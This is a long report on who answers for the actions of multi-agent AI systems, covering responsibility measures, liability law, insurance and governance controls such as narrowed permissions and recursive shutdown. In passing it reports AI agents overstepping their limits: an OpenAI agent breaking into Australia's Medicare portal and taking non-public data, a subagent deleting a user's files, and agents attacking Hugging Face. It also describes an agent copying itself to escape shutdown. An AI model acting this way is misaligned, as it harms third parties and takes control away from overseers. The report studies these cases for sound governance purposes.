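*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) acknowledges that even a precise measure of an agent's contribution doesn't establish who should answer for the result. Research on agent organisations, most of it older than today's language-model agents, starts from the agents' roles instead. In *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018), an agent responsible for a result has to make sure that it happens, either by achieving it or by delegating it to another agent. An orchestrator therefore can't escape responsibility just by delegating the work.

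Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, designed a protocol that settles who is accountable to whom, and for what, as agents join an organisation and work in it. An agent is accountable for a goal only if it explicitly accepted that goal. It can attach provisions, the conditions under which it can achieve the goal. The organisation may then assign the goal to the agent, which must achieve it as long as the provisions hold. Baldoni and colleagues verified properties of the protocol and implemented it.

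For the vendor payments, the checking agent might agree to match every invoice to a purchase order, provided it receives the orders. It must then account for any unmatched invoice, whether its error contributed a half or a sixth of the loss. A later paper, *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021), uses accountability to make systems more robust. When something abnormal happens, information about it should reach an agent that can act on it, so giving an account also helps to fix the problem.

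For coding agents, *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) similarly proposes recording responsibility separately for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change and deploying it, so that nobody has to work out after a failure who was responsible for each step.

### The checking agent under both views

In the earlier example, the records agent invented the invoice number INV-2093, and the checking agent wrongly reported that every invoice matched a purchase order. Suppose the company then paid the invoice. The table compares the checking agent's position in three versions of this example, considering only errors by the records agent and the checkers.

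| Version | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Under its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the only checker | 1 | 1/2 | Answers for the missed match |
| A second checker also misses the error, and either approval is enough | 1/2 | 1/6 | Answers for the missed match |
| It is the only checker, but the bank rejects the payment | 0 | 0 | Answers for the missed match |

The role-based view seems better in the last two versions. The checking agent did its job equally badly in all three, and the company would want to know that even when the bank happened to prevent the loss. If the orchestrator never sent the purchase orders, the checking agent doesn't have to answer for failing to match the invoices, because it wasn't given what its role requires, but it should still answer for reporting a match it couldn't have made. The formal measures would still count its approval as a cause.

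The formal measures also rely on roles more than they appear to. The payment would not have happened if the payments agent hadn't drafted the batch, so a model that includes ordinary actions gives that agent a degree of 1 as well. The table omits the agent because it made no error, but an investigator has to know what each agent was supposed to do to decide what counts as an error.

Assigning responsibility by role also leaves gaps. If no agent accepted the job of checking whether a supplier's bank details had changed, no agent is responsible for missing the change. A causal analysis would still show which agents could have stopped the payment, and so where to add the check.

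Acceptance also means less when the agent is a language model. The protocol works best if an agent knows what it can do and refuses or adds provisions when it can't do a job. A language model may agree to check every invoice without having the tools to do so. *Agents of Chaos* found that agents do not reliably act as if they were accountable to their owners, even though the agents and the people around them often treated the owner as the responsible party. An accepted role gives the company a standard for judging the agent's work, but little assurance that the agent will meet it.

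### What the formal measures require

The voting examples are simple because everyone knows the rule that turns votes into a result. But in a system of language models, an investigator has to estimate how each message affects the next agent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the common approach of rerunning an altered system, much as in counterfactual replay. Calculating the Shapley value requires a result for every possible group of agents, which means 16 groups for four agents and 1,024 for ten. Each group requires many reruns.

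Investigators can use reruns to estimate how often a change helps, but not to determine exactly what would have happened in the original run. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that when agents act partly at random, different causal models can fit their behaviour equally well but imply different answers about what would have happened. In their card-game experiments, they assumed that the investigator knew the agents' policies and every relevant random factor, and they searched exhaustively for causes. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces the computation by searching more selectively, but investigators would still need to know the policies and random factors.

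The alternatives are also harder to define. A card player can play only the cards in their hand, whereas a checking agent could have refused the invoice, asked for a better scan, alerted the employee or written many other messages. The agent may look decisive if the investigator compares its approval with a refusal, but may not if they compare it with a vague note of concern that the payments agent would have ignored.

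Blame is even harder to assign, because it depends on the probabilities the agent assigned at the time. A good trace shows that the checking agent's input included a warning, but not how likely the model then thought a forgery was. Asking the model afterwards produces an estimate of doubtful reliability. An investigator could instead use the beliefs a competent checker should have had, but somebody would have to set that standard, and invoice-checking agents have no body of professional practice comparable to the medical literature in the doctor's case.

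The degree of responsibility is much easier to use before anything goes wrong, when a designer knows the approval rule and doesn't need to guess at beliefs. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates faults. Suppose both checkers correctly refuse a forged invoice. If either approval could have released the payment, each refusal has degree 1 for the safe outcome, because one mistake would have lost the money. If the service requires both approvals, each refusal has degree 1/2, because a mistake by one checker alone would not have released the payment.

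## Which people and organisations answer for an agent's actions

Even if the company concludes that the checking agent was at fault for the false invoice, it can't recover the money from the agent, which owns nothing. Yan Chow, one of the experts quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, points out that AI also has no legal personhood, so nobody can sue it or send it to prison. The company could stop using the agent, but that is a poor substitute for dismissing an employee, because the same model may still be checking invoices for another customer. Rewriting the agent's instructions might prevent future errors but would not compensate anyone for the loss.

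### What each candidate controlled and could foresee

At least six parties could answer in the agent's place. Two useful points of comparison are what each could have done to prevent the harm and how much reason each had to expect it. The named owner in the table is an employee whom the deployer makes answerable for a particular agent.

| Candidate | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
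| Model developer | Training, built-in safeguards, warnings | Kinds of failure that recur across many customers |
| Framework or tool supplier | Default permissions, what a tool can do | Harm from an unsafe default |
| Deployer | Choice of agents, their access, approval rules | Which errors would cost the business most |
| Named owner | Daily settings, the power to stop the agent | Faults that resemble earlier incidents |
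| Approver | A yes or no to each request | Whatever the prompt shows |
| User | The wording of the request and its limits | The risks of a vague request |

One person can hold several of these positions. The finance employee is both user and approver, and in a small firm she might be the named owner too.

Control and foresight often belong to different parties. OpenAI knew before the July 2026 deletion that its model sometimes took destructive actions, but it couldn't know which directory on whose computer it would delete next. Shumer knew what was on his computer and chose full access, but he couldn't predict how a subagent would expand a variable. For the vendor payments, the deployer is usually the most responsible, because it knows what a wrong payment costs and could have made the payments service require proof of approval. The developer's share of the responsibility grows when the same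 failure occurs at many companies, because each customer may see it only once.

### The person who approved the payment

The approver is the easiest of the six to find, because her name is in the log. Suppose she handles 400 payment requests in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. Request 317 is for a forged invoice, and she approves it after seeing a prompt that shows the supplier's name and the amount, but not that the bank details changed the day before.

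The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He held individuals responsible if they contributed to the outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, though ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known better.

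The approver contributed to the payment, but she didn't know about the new bank details and could hardly have investigated them in 72 seconds. The manager who set her workload and the designer who left the bank details out of the prompt also contributed, and both had time to consider the risk. An investigator who followed Thompson would question all three. Thompson's approach works less well if each of them made a small, reasonable decision, because then nobody may deserve much blame for a large loss.

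Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. He thought that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't do this, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

This argument excuses little in the approver's case. Nobody could have predicted that the checking agent would pass this particular forgery, but anyone who deploys such an agent should expect it to pass some. Similarly, an employer can't predict which clerk will make a mistake or when, but still has a duty to plan for mistakes. Matthias's argument fits better when the kind of behaviour is new, as it arguably was when supposedly isolated agents organised an attack on Hugging Face, although each such incident makes the next one easier to foresee.

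Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can extend to new technology. People can demand an explanation, criticise a decision or insist on a change, and these responses don't all require the same degree of control. Here the company could reasonably ask the approver what she saw, criticise the manager for the workload and correct the agent. But this flexibility doesn't determine who bears the loss, and a company could use it to assign most of the responsibility to whoever is least able to object.

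Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for what it did, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's account fits this approver best. The log records the approval as a human decision, and both the approver's employer and the software supplier benefit if the inquiry stops there. Approval fatigue makes such errors likely, and the company created the conditions for it. But the approver would still deserve a good part of the blame if the prompt had warned her about the new bank details and she could have held the payment without trouble. An investigator therefore needs to establish how much time and information she had, and whether she could really have refused.

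### Whether managers need new methods

In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether they agreed with the statement "Holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches". MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 69% agreed or strongly agreed and 25% disagreed. Many of those who agreed thought that agents act too fast, and on too large a scale, for methods designed around human workers.

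The minority worried that treating AI as exceptional would distract companies from holding people and organisations accountable. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, argued that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and keep control through clear boundaries and monitoring. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai wrote that calls for new oversight models are often a way "to avoid naming a single accountable human".

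The percentages exaggerate the disagreement. Some panellists seem to have objected less to the need for new methods than to the statement's premise that people can hold AI accountable. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF objected that software can't be accountable at all, while Shelley McKinley of GitHub wanted new governance models and also expected the people who create and use agents to share responsibility. The panel is also a selected group, so its percentages don't measure opinion among managers in general.

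Dias's comparison with staff works for setting boundaries, but employees have jobs and reputations to protect, which gives managers some assurance that they can't get with an agent. Shah's approach of naming one person makes it clear whom to ask first. But if that person is the approver with 400 requests a day, it also creates a crumple zone, in which someone takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

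### Agency law and the airline's chatbot

Courts already have ways to make one party answer for another. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays damages for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under agency law, a principal is bound by what an agent does with the principal's authority. Both doctrines developed for agents that are legal persons. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

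Srinivasan, a law student, argues in a blog post on multi-agent liability that vicarious liability fails when agents delegate across companies. Company X's orchestrator may choose company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, without a person choosing that combination. The deployer may not even know which agents worked for it. She says the doctrine requires the principal to have authorised the agent's specific actions. That is too strict, since an employer can be liable for a driver's careless turn without having authorised it. The harder problem is deciding which of the three companies, or the deployer, is in the employer's position.

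A court can avoid this problem by treating the software as part of the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt to apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from the chatbot's answer said the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

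Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

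In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity is the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument implied, though people often quote it as the airline's own words. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its own carelessness, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent in law. In an academic mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

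The reasoning in the Air Canada case should still apply to a multi-agent system that a company presents to customers as its own service. A customer who receives a wrong answer shouldn't need to know which of five agents produced it. The case gives no guidance on how the company and its suppliers should divide the loss, because Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot and no supplier took part.

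### Negligence and California's AB 316

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of an AI liability bill, that courts may struggle with foreseeability when a system behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its deployer could expect.

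That bill is now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

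The law removes a defence that nobody is known to have used successfully. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged this and cited Air Canada's argument as an attempt to use it. It also noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the version before the committee because they feared courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text addresses this objection by expressly allowing evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault.

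If Shumer sued OpenAI in California over his files, he would have to show that OpenAI had been careless or had broken some other duty. OpenAI could not argue that the subagent had acted on its own, but it could argue that Shumer contributed to the loss by turning off the safeguards.

Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence that "the AI did it" when three companies' agents interact. Read literally, the law bars all three from using it, since each developed or used AI that allegedly contributed to the harm. But each can still blame the other two. The payments agent's maker could produce evidence that the checking agent's maker had tested its agent badly, and the checking agent's maker could blame the records agent's maker. If no company recorded the handoffs between agents, the plaintiff may be unable to prove who was careless, even though no defendant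 has used the barred defence.

### Product liability in the European Union

In a product liability claim under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

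According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For compensation, this closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap, because nobody has to be blameworthy. But the directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove it for certain products. A developer might use this defence for a new kind of failure, and courts will have to reconcile it with the preamble.

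The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A company that pays a forged invoice gets nothing under it, because it isn't a natural person and has lost only money. A user in France whose coding agent deletes her home directory could claim for lost family photographs, but not for files she used even partly for work. If she could restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, she might have no material loss to claim.

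A warning like the one in OpenAI's system card would not by itself make an otherwise defective agent safe in law. The manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the person harmed. A court could reduce that person's compensation if their own fault contributed to the harm. Switching off the sandbox might count as such a fault.

When a system has several suppliers, liability depends on the "manufacturer's control". A company that sells an orchestrator together with another firm's checking agent has consented to the integration. If a defect in the checking agent then causes damage, both the company and the agent's maker are liable. The victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other.

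The position is less clear if the orchestrator finds the checking agent in an open directory during the run. Under the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by failing to forbid it. The orchestrator's maker could argue that it did no more than this. A claimant could answer that designing software to select and use other agents goes further than making a connection possible. Srinivasan finds the same difficulty in American law, where courts would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product from parts it never chose.

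If the maker of the orchestrator wins that argument, the victim can still claim against the maker of the checking agent. The victim could also argue that the orchestrator itself was defective, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. The deployer isn't liable under the directive just for using the system, but could be if it built the system, put its own name on it, or substantially modified it and supplied it to others.

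The rules on evidence matter most when the trace is incomplete. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, and if the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but this is little help to a claimant when no logging law covers the multi-agent system. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works internally. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

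The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*), so it does not cover the July deletion. National preparations have been slow. Only Hungary had adopted its implementing law by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability rules, but withdrew it in 2025. Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) concludes that most of these claims remain a matter for national law.

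Great Britain may partly follow the EU in reforming product liability law. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes an unusual proposal for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of disproving it. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

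### Contracts between the companies

The company that paid the forged invoice would probably have to rely on its contracts. A contract can state who checks bank details, who keeps the logs and who pays for which errors, so it can settle questions in advance that courts would find difficult to decide later. It is the legal counterpart of the role an agent accepts, but the party that accepts a contract has money to pay for errors.

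Contracts also reflect bargaining power. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent the harm. That will often be the developer, but a deployer that gives its payments agent unlimited access to the bank could have prevented any resulting loss more easily than anyone else.

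A contract normally binds only the companies that signed it. The deployer's agreement with the orchestrator's supplier doesn't bind a stranger whose data an agent deletes, and the deployer may have no agreement with the supplier of a specialist agent that the orchestrator found during the run. A defendant that relies on a contract also has to prove the contract's terms. In the Moffatt case, Air Canada relied on conditions in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so the defence failed.

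### Joint liability, strict liability and insurance

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among three liability rules for losses caused by agents from several companies. Each company could be liable for the whole loss (joint and several liability), each could pay in proportion to its fault, or the law could presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

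Suppose, with invented figures, that someone loses £10,000. A court puts 60% of the fault on the developer of the records agent, 30% on the developer of the checking agent and 10% on the developer of the payments agent. The records agent's developer is insolvent. Under proportional liability, the victim recovers only the other two developers' shares, £4,000. Under joint liability, the victim can claim all £10,000 from the payments agent's developer, which may never recover the insolvent company's £6,000.

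The best objection to joint liability is that a company with a small part in the harm may have to pay for nearly all of it because it has the money. Large companies might respond by refusing to connect their agents with those of small suppliers. The EU directive allows such disproportionate payments to protect injured people, who had no say in the choice of suppliers. Joint liability also means that victims don't have to argue about each company's percentage of responsibility. The companies still need those percentages when they settle with each other, and the measures of responsibility in the previous section can give quite different results for the same events.

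Presuming that the orchestrator's developer is responsible gives the victim an obvious defendant. It also encourages the developer to keep good logs, which the developer would need to show that someone else was responsible. But the presumption could be unfair if the deployer chose the other agents or removed a safeguard, and a developer without access to the deployer's records might struggle to prove that the deployer did so.

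Strict liability could extend beyond manufacturers to those who operate AI systems. In a resolution of October 2020, the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI to be liable without fault. Victims would then not have to prove what a careful operator would have done, which is hard while few standards exist for running such systems. But strict liability on one party can weaken everyone else's reasons to take care. If the developer paid for every mistaken payment, its customers would have less reason to restrict what their agents can do. If operators always paid, developers would have less reason to fix a fault that affects every operator. Rules on contributory fault and recovery between companies reduce this problem, but they bring back much of the dispute about who did what.

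The same resolution proposed compulsory insurance for high-risk systems. Insurance would protect victims when a small supplier can't pay, and insurers could charge less to companies that limit permissions and keep traces. The main doubt is whether insurers can price the risk, because they have little history of losses. They also usually rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, but many agents run on a few models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. The European Parliament and Council left the matter open in the product liability directive, which requires the Commission to report on the availability of insurance when it evaluates the rules.

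### The Medicare portal

Organisations can also be made to answer outside court. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's internal agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Emails and text messages later tabled in parliament show what followed, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises them.

The agent was researching medical spending. It first failed to get non-public data from another government institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

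OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of earlier training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an email address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also attributed the delay to staff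 seeing the breach as a technical matter and looking for technical contacts. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Officials had earlier classed it as low impact.

Kwon did not blame the agent, and he could hardly have blamed another company, because OpenAI had developed the model, deployed it and was using it for its own purposes. That makes the case much simpler than one in which a payment passes through three suppliers' agents. Even so, the government depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

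By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had explained itself and changed some of its practices. It now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and it reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, which suggests how many claims one developer's insurer might face.

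The government had set up a taskforce and was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. It was also considering a requirement to report AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome one. Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

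## What governance proposals ask for

Two months before the Sydney hearing on the Medicare breach, Australia's industry department published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Gradient Institute on how organisations can govern systems of agents. It describes how such systems fail and which controls might help. The department paid the institute to prepare the report, which is not binding and makes no policy recommendations.

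Most other proposals are voluntary too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now at version 1.5, as advice for companies that use agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ask how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft by Bucci and Lu is still labelled "Pre-Draft" and has a placeholder for an abstract. The European Union's AI Act (2024) is the only binding law in this group.

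Two research papers add more technical ideas: one by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025).

| Proposal | Status and audience | What an agent may do | Why it acted | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Advisory report, August 2026; deployers, policymakers, researchers | Less than the agent that delegated to it, with a new check at each privileged action | Logs of the whole chain, including how each agent interpreted its input | A named owner for each agent |
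| IMDA | Voluntary guidance, updated June 2026; deployers | What the deployer allows in advance, with human approval of high-stakes steps | Logs of actions, decisions and interactions | People in the deploying organisation and its suppliers, with duties divided in advance |
| Booth and colleagues | Draft concept paper, February 2026; companies and public agencies | An open question, to be answered with existing standards | Tamper-proof logs of actions and intent, by a method still to be found | The user linked to the agent |
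| Bucci and Lu | Pre-draft, version 0.1; organisations and standards writers | What the principal granted, checked at the moment of action | A record of the authority the agent relied on | The principals in the delegation chain |
| AI Act | Law; providers and deployers of high-risk systems | What the provider's instructions for use allow | Automatic logs of events | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties |
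| Tomašev and colleagues | Research, February 2026; designers of agent systems | What the delegator clearly assigned | A record of who delegated what to whom | Whoever accepts liability at a set point in the chain |
| Chan, Wei and colleagues | Research, 2025; builders of shared infrastructure | What its certificates describe | Records tied to one particular agent | The person or company bound to the agent |

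The proposals are weakest on explaining why an agent acted. They mostly recommend recording its authority, instructions and inputs, but these records don't show how the model used them. Reid and colleagues also recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message. The payments agent's log might then show that the agent took "cleared" to mean that the employee had approved. But that log entry would be the model's own account, with the same weaknesses as any other explanation it writes.

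### Three tiers of common governance

Reid and colleagues classify systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. There are three tiers:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent. A company that runs its own orchestrator, records agent, checking agent and payments agent is in this tier.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run their own agents under shared rules. The payments agent might deal with suppliers' agents in a marketplace whose terms all the companies have accepted.
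- **Open environments.** No common authority covers the agents. The payments agent might deal with an unknown supplier's agent that it found on the web.

A company can leave the first tier without noticing. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends their own agent instead, the system now includes an agent that the company doesn't govern. The company may never have tested its agent with other agents.

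When a supplier runs the model, Reid and colleagues treat the supplier and the deploying organisation as joint deployers of a single agent, so the tiers don't mark the boundary between them. This keeps the tiers simple, but it puts a company whose agents all run on OpenAI's models in the first tier, even though the company can't change how OpenAI trains those models. The boundary matters because the July deletion depended partly on that training.

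The evidence for the second and third tiers is also thinner, so the analysis of them is partly a forecast. Reid and colleagues spoke to marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, except in coding. Several of their examples of dealings between companies still have a person on one side. Walmart, for instance, uses an agent to negotiate with human suppliers.

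### Tracing an action to an agent and an owner

Reid and colleagues divide attribution into finding which agent caused an outcome and finding who authorised that agent. The search for a cause can fail because the record is incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record, or because no decisive step exists, as when many reasonable actions combine to do harm.

The proposals treat the first two problems as solvable through better record-keeping. That seems too optimistic for the second problem, because the methods that Chen and colleagues tested usually missed the decisive step even with complete traces.

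Reid and colleagues conclude that when no step was decisive, only the whole group of agents can be said to have caused the harm. They therefore suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions. An organisation then knows who must explain what happened without first having to identify a single cause.

The search for a principal usually fails for more ordinary reasons, such as several agents sharing a service account, or one agent working for several people while the log doesn't record whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier and linking it to a named owner, who oversees the agent's setup and behaviour. Two payments agents started from the same template would then have different identifiers, even if one person owned both.

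Reid and colleagues want each agent to have a named owner who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that constrain it. Existing identity systems can already do this inside a company. Reid and colleagues base their claim that named owners improve accountability on an analogy with managers, who answer for their teams, and do not compare companies with and without such owners. An owner can also lack control over the agent. In the vendor-payment example, the finance manager may control the process while the software supplier controls the guardrails.

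### Narrowing, rechecking and stopping

The next control is attenuation, or narrowing permissions, which Reid and colleagues recommend at every handoff. Bucci and Lu explain that an employee who can delegate only all of her permissions or none may share her password, which brings back the problems of a borrowed login. They also warn that excess permissions add up when each participant grants slightly more than the task requires. Macaroons prevent authority from growing beyond the first grant, whereas token exchange leaves this to the server's policy.

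The principle has some experimental support, but the results depend on who sets the narrower limits and what they know about the task. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker worked well in simulation, while the MASDRIFT agents lost tools they needed when a model narrowed their permissions without being given the user's request.

Reid and colleagues also want a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay, a retry or a change of context. Bucci and Lu put the critical check just before execution. Reid and colleagues write that each agent should verify that its principal has sanctioned the request, but a payments agent that does this by rereading its handoff can repeat the orchestrator's mistake. Software that compares the payment with the employee's original request is more reliable. In MASDRIFT, a check of this kind intercepted at least 98% of attempted reserved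 calls, though only on synthetic tasks with explicit limits.

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents use fixed forms instead of free text when they hand tasks to each other, to help keep limits intact. They count these forms among the most valuable technical investments a company can make. In one of their examples, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. The booking agent guesses the departure airport and class of travel if the request is in free text, but if the request is a form, it finds those fields empty and asks for the details.

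Forms may do less to preserve a prohibition, since the supervisors in MASDRIFT often lost the user's limit even though a heading for it was required. Software that rejects empty fields would stop a supervisor from passing on a blank message, but it wouldn't detect that "mark for signature" is weaker than "send nothing until the clinician signs".

The last of these controls is recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that shuts down signals its subagents to do the same, and they signal theirs. An orchestrator that crashes may send no signal, so Reid and colleagues also recommend a time limit for each subagent and caps on the number of subagents, their calls and the resources they use. With a 30-minute limit, a subagent whose orchestrator crashes after five minutes could still work for another 25.

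The company still has to revoke the subagents' credentials separately. Recursive shutdown is sensible engineering, but Reid and colleagues support it with argument and report no test of how reliably it stops a large tree of agents.

### Where each control stops working

All of these controls depend on somebody having power over the agents. The table applies Reid and colleagues' analysis to each control.

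| Control | One organisation | Shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Covers every agent | Works across companies only with a shared identity system | Covers only agents whose operators choose to identify them |
| Narrower authority | Applies at every handoff | Each company controls its own agents, and shared terms must carry the limits across | A company can limit only its own agents |
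| Re-authorisation | Applies to every privileged action | Can prevent a commitment, but one company can't reverse it alone | Protects the company's own actions, but can't establish what the other side's agent may do |
| Recursive shutdown | Reaches every subagent | Each company stops its own agents, and a platform may suspend others | Nobody can stop agents across the whole environment |

Under shared rules, the first problem is that each company logs only its own side of a transaction. An investigator tracing a payment from buyer to supplier can follow it only as far as the buyer's records go. Reid and colleagues propose a common identity system and a shared log that reveals tampering. Each company would sign the records of its own agents.

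A company also can't undo a deal on its own. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's side may already be shipping goods or allocating stock, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

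A check just before the deal would have prevented this. The marketplace could also require both agents to confirm the terms in a structured form, or allow a cooling-off period. Each safeguard gives people time to intervene but slows the transactions that the companies wanted to automate. Shared definitions also help, because two companies' agents can use "delivery" to mean different things.

In an open environment, a company can't rely on agreements with other operators. It can identify its own agents, but it can't make other operators identify theirs, and an agent that cheats can return under a new identity. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for agents, in which security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

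Withdrawing a credential is also harder in a decentralised system, because no central provider can reliably tell everyone who might check it that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for a long time.

Recursive shutdown would fail completely if an agent could copy itself, obtain its own computing power and evade attempts to stop it. Reid and colleagues describe such an escape as a possible failure at this tier and suggest spending caps and less capable models as partial defences. They accept that the problem is at the edge of what a deployer can control.

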